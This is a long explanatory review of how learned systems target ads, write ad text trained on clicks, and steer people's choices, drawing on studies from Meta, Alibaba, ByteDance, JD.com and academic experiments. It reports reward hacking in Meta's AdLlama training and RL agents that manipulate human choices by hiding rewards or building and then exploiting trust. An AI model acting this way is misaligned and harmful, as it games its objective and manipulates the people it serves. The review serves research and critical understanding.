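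Uplift is also harder to estimate than a purchase rate. The shop can't see how the same customer would act both with and without the reminder, so it has to withhold the reminder from a random part of each group and compare the averages. With 1,000 regular customers getting the reminder and 1,000 not getting it, a purchase rate of 20% on either side would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The standard error of the uplift would be about 1.8 points, which is larger than the uplift itself.

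*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) tested both approaches on an experiment with more than 53,000 students at community colleges in New York. The City University of New York and the behavioural science organisation ideas42 had randomly chosen some of the students to receive extra emails and texts about renewing their federal financial aid. The messages raised the share who filed by the priority deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017, and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

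The researchers then estimated what would have happened in 2017 if the university had contacted only half of the students. One of their methods was a causal forest of 3,000 decision trees. Each tree splits the students by characteristics such as age and grades into groups whose responses to the reminders differ as much as possible. The researchers used a doubly robust estimate to evaluate every rule for choosing whom to contact, testing each one on students whose data had not been used to build it.

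| Which half gets the reminders | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| Those least likely to file without one | Less than a third |
| A random half | Half |
| Largest effect, according to the causal forest | 68% |
| Largest effect, according to a simpler model | About 75% |

Sending reminders to the students who seemed most at risk of missing the deadline did worse than picking students at random. Students who were unlikely to file were apparently also unlikely to respond to a text message, and the reminders had less effect on those who had dropped out. The group with the lower baseline rate was the worse target here but the better one in the shop example, so a baseline alone is not a reliable guide. Athey and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ascarza of a customer-retention programme, in which targeting the people most likely to leave did considerably worse than targeting by estimated effect.

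The simpler model in the last row assumes that a reminder adds the same amount to every student's log-odds of filing. If that amount is 0.25, a student with a 5% chance of filing moves to 6.3%, one with a 50% chance moves to 56.2%, and one with a 90% chance moves to 92.0%. Students in the middle gain the most, so the university should write to them first. This crude model beat the more flexible causal forest because the differences between students were moderate and the data were noisy, even with 25,000 students. A system that matches creatives to viewers will often face the same problem, because it has to estimate small effects in many groups.

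### Matching by personality

Unlike uplift models, which estimate who will respond without a theory of why, psychological targeting starts from the theory that people respond better to messages that suit their personality. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known field test of this approach, three advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people.

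Facebook did not let advertisers target by personality, so the researchers used Likes, the pages and topics that users had marked as favourites. They used a database of millions of users' Likes and personality scores to find which Likes went with which traits. For example, people who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverted, and people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted.

In the first campaign, for a British beauty retailer, women who saw an ad that matched their presumed level of extraversion were 1.54 times as likely to buy as women who saw a mismatched one. There were 238 purchases among the about 1.58 million women who saw matched ads and 152 among the 1.55 million who saw mismatched ads, a difference of roughly 53 purchases per million women reached. There was no difference in clicks.

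The second campaign advertised a crossword app and matched ads to users' openness, meaning how far they prefer novelty to convention. Matching made users 1.38 times as likely to click and 1.31 times as likely to install the app, mainly because of its effect on people low in openness. The third campaign promoted a puzzle game to an audience that leaned introverted. When a quieter text about winding down after a hard day replaced the company's loud standard text, the install rate rose from 0.32% to 0.37%. Matz and colleagues consider these results conservative because they inferred each person's personality from a single Like. They also warn that someone could use the method to aim online casino ads at people with traits associated with pathological gambling.

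Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, replied that the campaigns can't support causal conclusions, because other factors may be linked both to who got which ad and to who responded. Facebook's delivery system selects which members of an audience see an ad, favouring those predicted to respond. In the crossword campaign, among users low in openness, the matching ad reached 18,210 people and the mismatched one 8,926, a gap that an even random split would not produce. This comparison drove the result for installs. The design cancels out any general advantage of one ad or one audience, but it doesn't remove the bias that arises if the delivery system selected the likeliest responders to each ad separately.

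Survey experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who sees what, but many measure opinions of an ad instead of sales. Large language models have made these experiments easy to run because they can write a version of the message for each personality. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz and others tested AI-written iPhone ads. For each standard deviation increase in extraversion, participants were willing to pay about $33 more for the phone in the ad written for extraverts. The corresponding increase for openness was $19, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

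Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky also reported in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) that people rated political ads as more persuasive when the ads matched their personality. Across four studies, 2,851 people in Britain each rated ten ads in Facebook's format. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) describes the individual effects as small. Telling people about the targeting doesn't remove the advantage, according to *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*.

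Larger studies have found less support for tailoring. The biggest involved 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues, according to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports that personalisation was ineffective in that study. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites other large studies in which tailoring added little to a strong generic prompt.

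Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, found that participants chose AI-written ads tailored to particular personalities about as often as human-written ones (51.1% of the time). In a second experiment, where the ads used general appeals such as authority or scarcity, participants chose the AI's version 59.1% of the time. The second experiment also added pictures to the text, but the results suggest that the AI's advantage came more from general persuasive skill than from matching a message to a trait.

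Researchers disagree partly because they compare tailored messages with different things. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested donation appeals that were generic, tailored to the recipient, or tailored to the wrong kind of person. The correctly tailored appeals raised more money than the generic ones in only one of its two studies, and the mismatched appeals consistently did worst. If mismatching does harm, then comparing matched ads with mismatched ones, as Matz and colleagues did in their first two campaigns, overstates what a company that already has a good general ad would gain from tailoring. Their third campaign used a general ad for comparison and had the smallest relative gain in conversions of the three.

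Researchers have also tested tailoring less often than the debate about it suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation. A weak result for tailoring by personality or demographics is not enough to judge systems like Pinterest's, which match creatives directly to behaviour and don't need to classify viewers by personality.

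### Testing creatives on different people

The objection to the personality campaigns applies to much of what advertisers learn from platforms. To compare two ads, an advertiser can use the platform's A/B testing tool, which randomly decides which ad each user is eligible to see. The delivery system then chooses among the eligible users, favoring those likely to respond to that particular ad. As a result, the two ads reach different kinds of people, a pattern known as divergent delivery.

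*Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) uses an invented example to show how the better ad can lose such a test. The audience consists of "Poets" and "Quants", and the advertiser compares an ad based on words with one based on numbers. The first two rows give each ad's uplift in percentage points.

| | Words ad | Numbers ad |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift among Poets | 12 | 8 |
| Uplift among Quants | 31 | 29 |
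| Share of Quants among those who see it | 42% | 74% |
| Uplift in the test results | 20 | 24 |

The words ad works better on both groups. The numbers ad wins the test because the platform sent it mostly to Quants, who respond strongly to either ad. If both ads had reached the same mix of people, with 57% Quants, the words ad would have won by 23 to 20. The advertiser can't discover the mistake because the platform doesn't disclose the user types it uses. Adding a control group that sees no ad doesn't solve the problem. It gives a sound estimate of each ad's uplift among the people that ad reached, but the two ads still reached different mixes of people.

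In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025), Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, measured how often the ads in a Meta A/B test reach different kinds of people. They compared the audiences in 181,890 tests on demographics, activity and the 72 numbers Meta's ad system uses to summarise each user. In 22% of the comparisons, the audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful gap. In 3,204 tests that compared an ad with no ad, only 0.16% of the differences were that large.

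Burtch and colleagues stress that Meta intends its A/B tests to work this way. Most advertisers want to know which campaign will do better under normal delivery, so the choice of audience is part of what they are buying. This argument holds if the advertiser keeps using the ads on the same platform, but not if a company wants to put the winning slogan on posters or a psychologist wants to learn how people react to words. Braun and Schwartz accept that the purpose matters, but in the American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025), they object to presenting such results as if they came from balanced experiments.

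Braun and Schwartz think advertisers cannot turn the effect off. Burtch and colleagues found no sign of it when both ads had the same objective, audience, budget, bidding and placement, but only three of the 181,890 tests met all of these conditions. A search of two years of records found 17 more. Twenty tests and a case study are weak evidence that matching these settings is a general remedy, and Burtch and colleagues don't claim that it always works.

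Pinterest can make fair comparisons that an outside advertiser can't, because its exploration shows some viewers a creative chosen at random. Divergent delivery doesn't undermine the 3.09% gain in Pinterest's own test, because the test compared whole selection systems and the new one is designed to send different creatives to different people.

### How a picture changes who sees the ad

Learned delivery also affects who finds out about a job or a flat. Ali and colleagues studied this on Facebook in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019). They built audiences from randomly generated phone numbers, so that any skew would come from the delivery system, not the advertiser's targeting. *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising* (2024) recounts that Facebook still directed makeup ads to women.

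Some of the skew comes from prices. When Ali and colleagues ran the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50, it reached a higher proportion of women at larger budgets. This fits an earlier hypothesis that women cost more to advertise to, so a campaign with a small budget loses more of the auctions to reach them.

The picture matters too. *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising* reports an audit on Instagram that used 24 ads with different skin tones and either cropped or uncropped pictures. The ads reached 34,419 users.

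| Picture | Women among viewers | Viewers aged 18–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Dark skin, cropped | 52.5% | 41.1% |
| Dark skin, uncropped | 80.3% | 54.6% |
| Light skin, cropped | 39.2% | 33.1% |
| Light skin, uncropped | 84.4% | 61.9% |

Cropping changed the proportion of women in the audience by 28 percentage points for the pictures with dark skin and by 45 points for those with light skin. Skin tone made less difference, and the direction of its effect depended on the cropping. A designer who crops a photograph to tidy it up could substantially change the ad's audience without knowing it.

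Braun and Schwartz found a milder case in 2018, when they tested recruitment ads for the City of Detroit. The city wanted applicants who represented its residents, so both men and women could be shown the ads. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw the ads for domestic violence officers, which pictured mostly women, and 47.4% of those who saw the ads for patrol officers, which had a man in the foreground. The ads differed in the job as well as the picture, so the test can't show which caused the gap.

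Braun and Schwartz could see this gap because Facebook breaks down its reports by gender. It does not report race, so Ali and colleagues inferred it using North Carolina's voter records, which list each voter's race. They uploaded lists of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, so a viewer's location indicated their race. They found that delivery could be skewed by race as well. About a tenth of the deliveries fell outside the chosen areas and could not be classified. An advertiser without such records has no comparable way to check for racial skew.

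## Writing new variants with models trained on clicks

The systems described so far choose among existing variants. Language models can write new ones, but fluent text doesn't necessarily attract clicks. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Alibaba tested product titles written by a language model from a simple prompt, they had a 9.83% lower CTR than titles written by people. Several companies have therefore used click records to train the writing model.

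*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that Meta trained on clicks to write new versions of ad text. It is built into the tool advertisers use to set up Facebook ads. An advertiser who types "Spend your weekend with a new book! Come visit the bookstore today." gets several rewordings, which they can accept, edit or ignore. They can run up to five texts with the same ad, and Meta's delivery system shows the best-performing ones more often.

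Meta launched the tool in November 2023 with a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 trained to imitate sample rewrites. A larger language model wrote the samples, following instructions such as "make actionable" or "pose as a question". For an improved version, contractors wrote some of the samples. A model trained this way can only learn to write ads like the samples, which may not be the ads people click most. AdLlama starts from the improved version and is trained further on what Facebook users clicked.

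### From clicks to a reward model

Before the tool existed, many advertisers already wrote several texts for the same ad and let Meta test them. The engineers took English texts that had each been shown at least 2,000 times, paired those that shared the same picture, title and audience, and marked the one with the higher CTR as the winner. This gave them about 7 million pairs. They paired texts this way because property ads and restaurant ads get very different CTRs whatever their wording.

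They then trained a reward model, which gives each text a score r. The Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into a prediction:

chance that text 1 beats text 2 = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 0.5 gives 62%. Training adjusts the model to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

loss = −ln σ(r of the winner − r of the loser)

The loss is 0.47 if the actual winner's score is 0.5 higher than the other text's, and 0.97 if it is 0.5 lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so the model never has to predict a CTR. Jiang and colleagues also tried a model that did predict each text's CTR, and found it worse at ranking similar texts.

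The reward model picked the winner in about 57% of pairs it had not seen in training, where guessing would get 50%. Some of the errors probably come from noise in the labels. If two texts have true CTRs of 3.0% and 3.3%, the worse one will be ahead on clicks over a quarter of the time after 2,000 showings each. Divergent delivery may also have skewed the labels, although Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference in CTR to the wording alone.

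A weak reward model can still be useful. If two texts differ in CTR by 10%, choosing between them with 57% accuracy instead of at random raises the expected CTR by only about 0.7%, but training can apply that small advantage repeatedly across many possible wordings.

### Training the writer

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model writes a text, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO changes the language model slightly so that high-scoring texts become more likely. Over many ads, training maximises the average of

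r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − α · length(y)

Here x is the advertiser's original text, y is the rewrite, and π is the language model being trained. π_ref is a fixed reference model, normally a copy of π from before this stage. The constants β and α set the strength of the two penalties.

The first term favours texts that the reward model expects to win clicks. The second, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model has moved from the reference:

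KL = average of ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the texts that the new model writes

If the model writes a text 20 times as often as the reference would, that text adds a penalty of about 3β, because ln 20 is about 3. The penalty keeps the model close to ordinary ad language, for which the reward model's scores are more reliable. Without the third term, the model tended to write longer and longer texts. None of the three terms checks whether a text is true, so the objective does not rule out deception that wins clicks.

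The penalties did not fully solve the problem they were meant for. After enough training, the reward kept rising while the texts became irrelevant or repetitive. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to overoptimisation, also called reward hacking, in which the language model learns to produce texts that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. They used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small round of human ratings to choose a version of the language model from earlier in training.

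### The ten-week trial

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 17,217 American advertisers AdLlama and another 17,632 the improved imitation model. The 34,849 advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. Those with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher CTR (p = 0.03). That is roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%, or two more clicks per thousand showings. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13% for the relative gain, so the trial is much better evidence that AdLlama helped than of how much it helped. Dividing all clicks by all showings gives a CTR of 3.44% with AdLlama and 3.04% with the imitation model, a gain of 13%.

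Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, about 19.9 each instead of 16.8, although they didn't create more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. But it also gave the delivery system more variations of each ad to choose from, so some of the extra clicks may come from that choice and not from better writing. Since both groups had an AI tool, the trial can't show whether AdLlama writes better ads than people do.

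Meta would have preferred to train on conversions but used CTR because purchases are so rare that conversion data would have been much noisier. AdLlama also learned from a single round of past data on ad texts written by people, and never from the results of its own ads. The reward model did not account for whether an advertiser would approve a text, although no text runs without that approval. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a later version could weight each text's CTR by the chance that an advertiser selects it.

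### Learning from the model's own ads

Alibaba's system, published in July 2025, learns from the live results of AI-written texts. Its engineers had a model write five titles for each of 200,000 products, imitating a different successful title each time. For two weeks, the platform showed these titles alongside the human-written one to 5% of its traffic. The engineers then paired each new title that had a higher click-through rate than the human-written one with that human-written title, which gave them 500,000 training pairs.

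Asking a model for more titles per product without giving it examples lowered the share that beat the human-written title from 41% to 26%. With a different example for each title, the share stayed at around 50%.

The engineers then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model. If training maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence, the best possible language model satisfies

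r(y) = β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + a constant

so the language model's own probabilities imply a reward for every text. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry loss cancels the constant and gives

loss = −ln σ(β [ln(π(winner) / π_ref(winner)) − ln(π(loser) / π_ref(loser))])

Training therefore makes the winning title more likely, and the losing one less likely, than they were at the start.

An early attempt with 50,000 pairs failed, and its titles beat the human ones on only 42.1% of products. Chen and colleagues attribute this to noise, because most products got few views. A model trained on products with up to 100 views picked the better title 52.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for one trained on products with more than 500. The engineers therefore ran a second, identical test group and halved the weight of any pair in which the new title didn't win in both groups. They also gave more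 weight to larger wins.

| How the model produced its titles | Products on which the new title won | CTR compared with human titles |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 41.0% | −9.83% |
| Imitating one successful title | 48.7% | −0.6% |
| Training to copy the best tested titles | 52.3% | +0.92% |
| Ordinary DPO | 56.0% | +3.48% |
| DPO weighted by reliability and size of win | 60.2% | +4.76% |

Alibaba has used the system on all of the platform's traffic since late 2024. At that scale, the gain in CTR was smaller, at 1.11%, and revenue per thousand showings rose by 1.02%. Unlike Meta's trial, this one compared AI titles with human ones, but the human titles were often strings of keywords, which a professional copywriter could probably have improved on too. Because the AI title is the preferred one in every training pair, the model never learns from cases where the human wording was better.

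### Titles and pictures for groups of viewers

A model trained on overall CTR learns to write for the majority. Writing a separate text for every viewer would avoid this but take too much computing power on a platform with hundreds of millions of users. *HLLM-Creator* (Chen, Ran and colleagues, 2025) describes a compromise that ByteDance uses for search ads on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok.

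One language model turns each ad title into a list of numbers, and a second condenses up to 500 ads that a user has clicked into a similar list that represents the user. ByteDance then sorts its users into 256 clusters. For each ad, a third model writes titles for the few clusters most likely to be interested. It bases each title on the original title, the product's selling points and the cluster's typical user. Users in one cluster might see titles about "health" and "smart" features, while those in another see titles about value for money. The system writes the titles in advance, and they compete with the existing ones whenever someone searches.

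Clicks have a smaller role in ByteDance's system than in Meta's or Alibaba's. The system learns each user's interests from clicks, but the model that writes titles is trained on examples written by another language model, because advertisers hardly ever produce separate titles for different groups. ByteDance used an automatic check for invented facts and discarded about three quarters of these examples. A quarter of the trained model's titles still failed the same check, so another filter screens titles before they go live.

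In a live test, personalised titles raised an internal metric called advertiser score by 0.476%. When a personalised title won the competition, the click-through rate was 1.789% higher than with the best of the other titles. Both gains are relative to a system that already included AI-written titles.

JD.com, another large Chinese retailer, applied preference training to pictures in *One Size, Many Fits* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, February 2026). The method divides each product's viewers into at most five groups. The groups vary by product because the differences between viewers that matter also vary. In the paper's examples, men and women prefer different pictures of a smartphone, while preferences for pictures of shoes differ between younger and older people.

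A reward model learns to predict which of two pictures a given group of users will click more often. A language model writes a description of a background, and an image generator draws it around the photograph of the product. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the language model more likely to write descriptions whose pictures the reward model scores highly for that group. JD.com tested the system for a week on 10,000 products.

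| Picture generator | CTR |
|---|---|
| Before training on click preferences | 1.46% |
| Same method without information about groups | 1.48% |
| Earlier system trained on overall CTR | 1.51% |
| Trained on the preferences of each group | 1.54% |

Lu and colleagues emphasise the 5.5% gain over the model before preference training. The gain of about 2% over the earlier system is a better measure of what the groups add.

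### Ads for one viewer, and videos that change

JD.com's researchers have since tried to generate an ad's picture and text together for a single person. *Design Your Ad* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, May 2026) presents a model that writes the text first and then continues the same sequence to produce the picture, so that the two fit together. To personalise them, the model uses ten products the user has clicked, mostly ones similar to the advertised product, and discards the parts of those ads that seem irrelevant. A user might have clicked a lipstick ad for its pink background and a bookshelf ad for the words "baby grade".

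The evaluation compared the generated ads with ads that 500 users had clicked. Using click histories raised the score on a standard measure of overlapping wording from 0.225 to 0.435, but raised picture similarity only from 0.617 to 0.634. This is weaker evidence than a live test would give, because a new ad that resembles a clicked one might not get clicked itself, especially since the person may have clicked the original because of the product.

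In *NextAds*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose video ads that the system revises between showings. One software agent would plan the video, a second would produce it, a third would check it for quality and legal problems, and a fourth would turn the check results and the viewer's reactions into instructions for the next version. If a viewer swiped away early, for example, the next video would open faster. A series of ads for an espresso machine might begin with someone waiting for coffee on a busy weekday, then show a relaxed routine at home, and end with a prompt to buy.

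So far this is mostly a plan. Xu and colleagues built demonstrations and had another AI model score videos for 250 pairs of users and products on each of two tasks. On standalone ads, the score for matching the viewer's preferred style rose from 1.77 to 7.12 out of 10 when the system knew the viewer's history. For ads inserted into another video, personalisation lowered the scores for accurate presentation of the product from 9.58 to 7.89 and for variety from 9.64 to 2.80. One Adidas ad made for a Nike fan contained patterns resembling Nike's logo. The researchers didn't test the videos on real viewers. They warn that learning which approach works on each person could lead to undue influence, and that ads that blend into the surrounding video are harder to recognise as ads.

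### What Meta offered advertisers in 2026

Products on sale are more modest than NextAds but are moving towards it. In June 2026, Meta began giving selected advertisers a tool that identifies which of their ads are doing well, generates new ones based on them, and tests those. *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes the company's description of this as "closing the loop between what's performing and what comes next". The tool also uses a brand's earlier ads and posts to match its style. Meta's description fits both a model that is retrained on the results and one that is only given successful ads as examples.

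In October, Meta presented its Ads Creative Studio. According to MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026), marketers can use it to turn one video into several versions with different audio, lengths, captions, text overlays or end scenes. Methods like those in the previous two sections can then select among these versions.

### Learning the price along with the words

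A seller who controls the price can train on purchases instead of clicks, and can learn the price at the same time. The description and the price affect each other. Suppose that 20% of viewers would buy a product at $10 and 12% at $15. The seller earns $2.00 per viewer at $10 and $1.80 at $15, so $10 is better. If a new description raises these shares to 25% and 20%, the seller earns $2.50 per viewer at $10 and $3.00 at $15, and should now charge $15, which means that buyers who would have bought at $10 anyway also pay more.

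*Marrying Pricing and Advertising with LLMs* (Barro, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that learns both how to write an ad and what price to set. One model writes the ad, and a second estimates the chance of a purchase at each price. The second model usually picks the price with the highest expected revenue but occasionally tries a random one, as in epsilon-greedy exploration. Both models can update after each batch of sales or refusals, and the ad-writing model again receives a KL penalty for moving too far from ordinary text.

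The trained writer raised expected revenue over an untrained writer using the same pricing model by 5.69%, 5.18% and 55.96% in three artificial markets, and by 5.81% in a simulation based on real marketplace listings. The 55.96% gain arose because the simulated buyers rewarded one feature of the text, which the writer learned to include more often. The tests involved no real buyers, so the results depend on how closely the simulated demand resembles real demand.

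### Replacing live tests with simulated users

Every real test uses up traffic and time. *AGENT A/B* (Lu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that six practitioners said a new feature takes from three months to more than a year to go from idea to decision, partly because teams compete for users to test on. If AI models could predict how people would react, companies could screen far more variants before showing any to users.

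Lu and colleagues gave 1,000 language-model agents invented personalities and shopping goals and let them browse Amazon's live website. Half saw the usual list of search filters and half saw a shorter one. The agents with the shorter list made 414 purchases and the others made 403. A parallel test on two million people also favored the shorter list. Lu and colleagues call the difference between the agent groups statistically significant, but a standard test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.37, so it could easily be chance. Guessing would also match the direction of a single human test half the time. The agents searched less than human shoppers, 1.4 times per session against 6.4. Lu and colleagues present the method as a complement to human tests, not a replacement.

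Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, reports a much larger check, on 330 real A/B tests of web pages. Google's Gemini 3 Flash looked at screenshots of both versions and voted repeatedly on which had won, seeing them in both orders. Raw accuracy would be misleading here because the new version won 76% of the tests in the collection, so a judge that always picks the new version would look good. Dooskin therefore uses Cohen's kappa:

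κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Always picking the new version gives a κ of 0, and perfect prediction gives 1. Gemini scored 0.141. On the tests with a statistically significant winner it scored 0.108, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.049 to 0.264, so it may have had no skill. It picked the recorded winner more often when the result was not significant. Dooskin's explanation is that the model's predictions follow the same folk wisdom about what ought to win as the people who compiled the collection.

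A larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did no better. More votes didn't help much either, because 16 votes contained about as much information as two independent ones. Keeping only the half of the tests with the most lopsided votes raised κ to 0.311 among those with a significant winner. But when Dooskin tried a stricter version of this rule on new tests, κ was −0.100 for the 33 unanimous predictions, a sample too small to be conclusive. Fifteen human experts also did no better than chance, although they often agreed with one another.

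Dooskin works for Squoosh, which sells this kind of screening, so the mostly negative results are more credible. AdLlama's reward model picked the winner of a pair 57% of the time, when chance is 50%. That corresponds to a κ of 0.14, almost the same as Gemini's score on the web pages. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but they illustrate why a weak predictor can help to train a writing model and still be a poor substitute for a test. Training averages the predictor's judgements over millions of texts, whereas a company deciding between two pages needs a single judgement to be right.

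## How far learned presentation moves people's choices

The live tests described so far mostly compare one competent presentation with another. AdLlama's gain in CTR, for instance, was over another AI writer. To see how far a system can steer people, researchers need a known starting point, such as two equally good options or products randomly picked for promotion. Experiments of this kind have found effects ranging from about one percentage point to about forty.

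### Steering people between two squares

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) used a very simple choice. Participants on the crowdworking site Amazon Mechanical Turk chose between a left and a right square 100 times, and after each choice saw either a smiley face worth one cent or a sad face. Before each choice, the system assigned a reward to the left square, the right square, both or neither. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session. Its objective was to make the participant choose one particular square, the target, as often as possible.

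Learning this on real people would take far too many practice sessions, so the researchers first built an artificial participant. They took the choices of 484 people who had done the task earlier and trained a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running memory of past events, to predict each next pick. Training minimised

loss = −sum of ln(predicted chance of the pick the person actually made)

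A second network then learned to place the rewards by training on the artificial participant with reinforcement learning. It received its own reward each time the artificial participant picked the target. In the final experiment, the first network tracked what each real participant had done so far, and the second used that record to place the next rewards.

The 157 new participants picked the target 70% of the time, compared with an expected 50% if placement had made no difference. The system influenced them somewhat less than it had the artificial participant, which picked the target 76.4% of the time.

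Its main tactic was to hide the other square's rewards. It first placed several rewards in a row behind the target, until the participant settled on it. It then placed the other square's rewards on turns when the participant was unlikely to pick that square. If someone is 90% likely to pick the left square each time, they would find only about two of twenty rewards placed behind the right one this way. The target therefore seems to the participant to give rewards more often, even though both squares hold 25.

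The system also saved rewards by giving only occasional ones to participants who had settled on the target, which was enough to keep them there. If they strayed, a short burst of rewards brought them back. Some participants tended to try the other square once and then return, so the system put a reward behind that square just after they had left it.

These tactics depend on how people in particular learn. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a system against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that moves its estimate of an option's value towards each new result:

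new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

Each system learned the weaknesses of whatever it was trained on. The one trained on Q-learners got them to pick the target 73.4% of the time, but managed only 58.1% with the artificial human. The one trained on human data got Q-learners to pick the target only 55.2% of the time.

The researchers tried the method on two more tasks. In one, participants had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one, and the system could change only the order of the 350 shapes. Participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The system put more of the rare shapes near the end, when people make more mistakes. It had no information about how the individual participant was doing.

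The other was a ten-round investment game. In each round the participant could send part of 20 units to a partner. The amount sent was tripled, and the partner decided how much to send back. Playing the partner, a system trained to maximise its own earnings started with generous repayments, then cut them sharply, and repaid nothing in the last round. When the researchers rewarded the system for equalising the two players' earnings, it repaid generously early on to build trust and then shared the proceeds more evenly.

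### Psychological principles against mathematical models

An open contest, the Choice Engineering Competition, used the same two-square task to test whether mathematical models of learning steer people better than psychological principles do. Research teams submitted rules for placing 25 rewards behind each square, and the organisers tested these rules on 3,521 participants. Some rules fixed the whole reward sequence in advance, while others adapted to the participant's picks.

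Yonatan Loewenstein, Ohad Dan and Ori Plonsky reported in *Nature Communications* in 2025 that mathematical models can be more effective than psychological intuition, according to Technion UK (2025). Their conclusion seems to concern the fixed sequences, where the margin was small. In *Behind RaCaS*, one of the competing teams reports that its best fixed sequence, designed by intuition, got about 64% of picks for the target, which was not significantly different from the winning sequence's result.

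The most effective rule in the competition, RaCaS, was an adaptive one that the same team drew from psychology. As Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) explain in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, colleagues who tested earlier versions kept saying they had worked out the logic, so the team designed RaCaS to give people a pattern to find. It rewards every second choice of the target at first, later every third, then every fourth and every fifth, and shortens the gaps again towards the end. Choosing the other square interrupts the pattern, which resumes only when the person returns to the target.

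Participants picked the target 69.8% of the time, close to the 70% that Dezfouli and colleagues got with two neural networks and data from 484 people, although the participants were different. On a task this simple, a good hunch about people apparently worked as well as a trained system, but a learning system can look for such a tactic without anyone having the hunch.

The steering cost participants little money. Under RaCaS they won about 25 rewards on average, the same as they would have won by picking at random. Those who divided their picks fairly evenly between the squares won 28, compared with 24.6 for the rest, a difference of about three cents at one cent per reward.

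Shani-Narkiss and colleagues think participants were drawn to regularity for its own sake. Their experiment doesn't establish this, as they partly acknowledge. Participants who tried the other square usually found nothing there, so ordinary learning from rewards would also have led them back to the target.

These systems controlled when people received rewards and did not change any pictures or words, so their closest commercial counterpart is probably an app that decides when to offer discounts or bonuses. The participants also had no initial reason to prefer the left option or the right one. Someone who already knows which hotel they want should be harder to influence.

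### Nudges inside recommenders

Experiments with real recommendation lists are closer to the subject, although researchers usually pick the nudges by hand. Alves, Jannach and colleagues (2023), in *Digitally nudging users to explore off-profile recommendations*, studied 1,064 users of a Brazilian book recommendation site. Each user named their favourite genres and then saw 24 books in an app built for the study, with every second book from a genre they had not chosen. For about half of the users, each book from outside their chosen genres carried a label such as "Recommended by Stephen King", "90% liked this book" or "Favorited 36 times today".

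The labels raised the share of unfamiliar books on users' reading lists from about 30% to 36%, or roughly three more unfamiliar books for every ten users. Users also opened the details of more books and took 5.5 minutes to choose instead of 4.2. They may have taken longer because they were more interested or because the labels distracted them.

A questionnaire, which 762 of the users completed, suggests a cost. All the answers are on a scale from 1 to 5.

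| | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the books I chose | 4.19 | 4.05 |
| Satisfied with the app | 4.25 | 4.10 |
| Understood why the app recommended these books | 4.18 | 4.03 |
| Would use the app again | 4.48 | 4.31 |

The books were the same in both groups, so if the difference is real, the labels must have caused it. Each of the four drops is statistically significant when tested separately, but the researchers tested twelve questions, and none of the four would remain significant after a strict correction for that. Alves and colleagues also call their design an extreme case, because half of the list had a label. About 100 people in each group left written comments, and none of them mentioned the labels. The researchers also made up the numbers in one kind of label, which said how many people had favourited the book that day.

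*Nudges for News Recommenders* (Mattis, Heitz and colleagues, 2025) reports a seven-day field experiment with a news app in the United Kingdom that tested two ways to get people to read more environmental news. Placing the articles prominently and highlighting them made people select them more often, read them for longer and remember more of their content. Having software rewrite the articles in simpler language had no significant effect. Neither change lowered users' satisfaction.

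In this case position mattered more than wording, perhaps because people see an article's position before they read any of it. Mattis's dissertation, *Nudging news engagement*, calls the effects of such nudges relatively small and gives the example of people being 1.5 times as likely to click a nudged article. That would raise a click rate of 4% to about 6%, or two more readers in a hundred.

### The dispute over the average nudge

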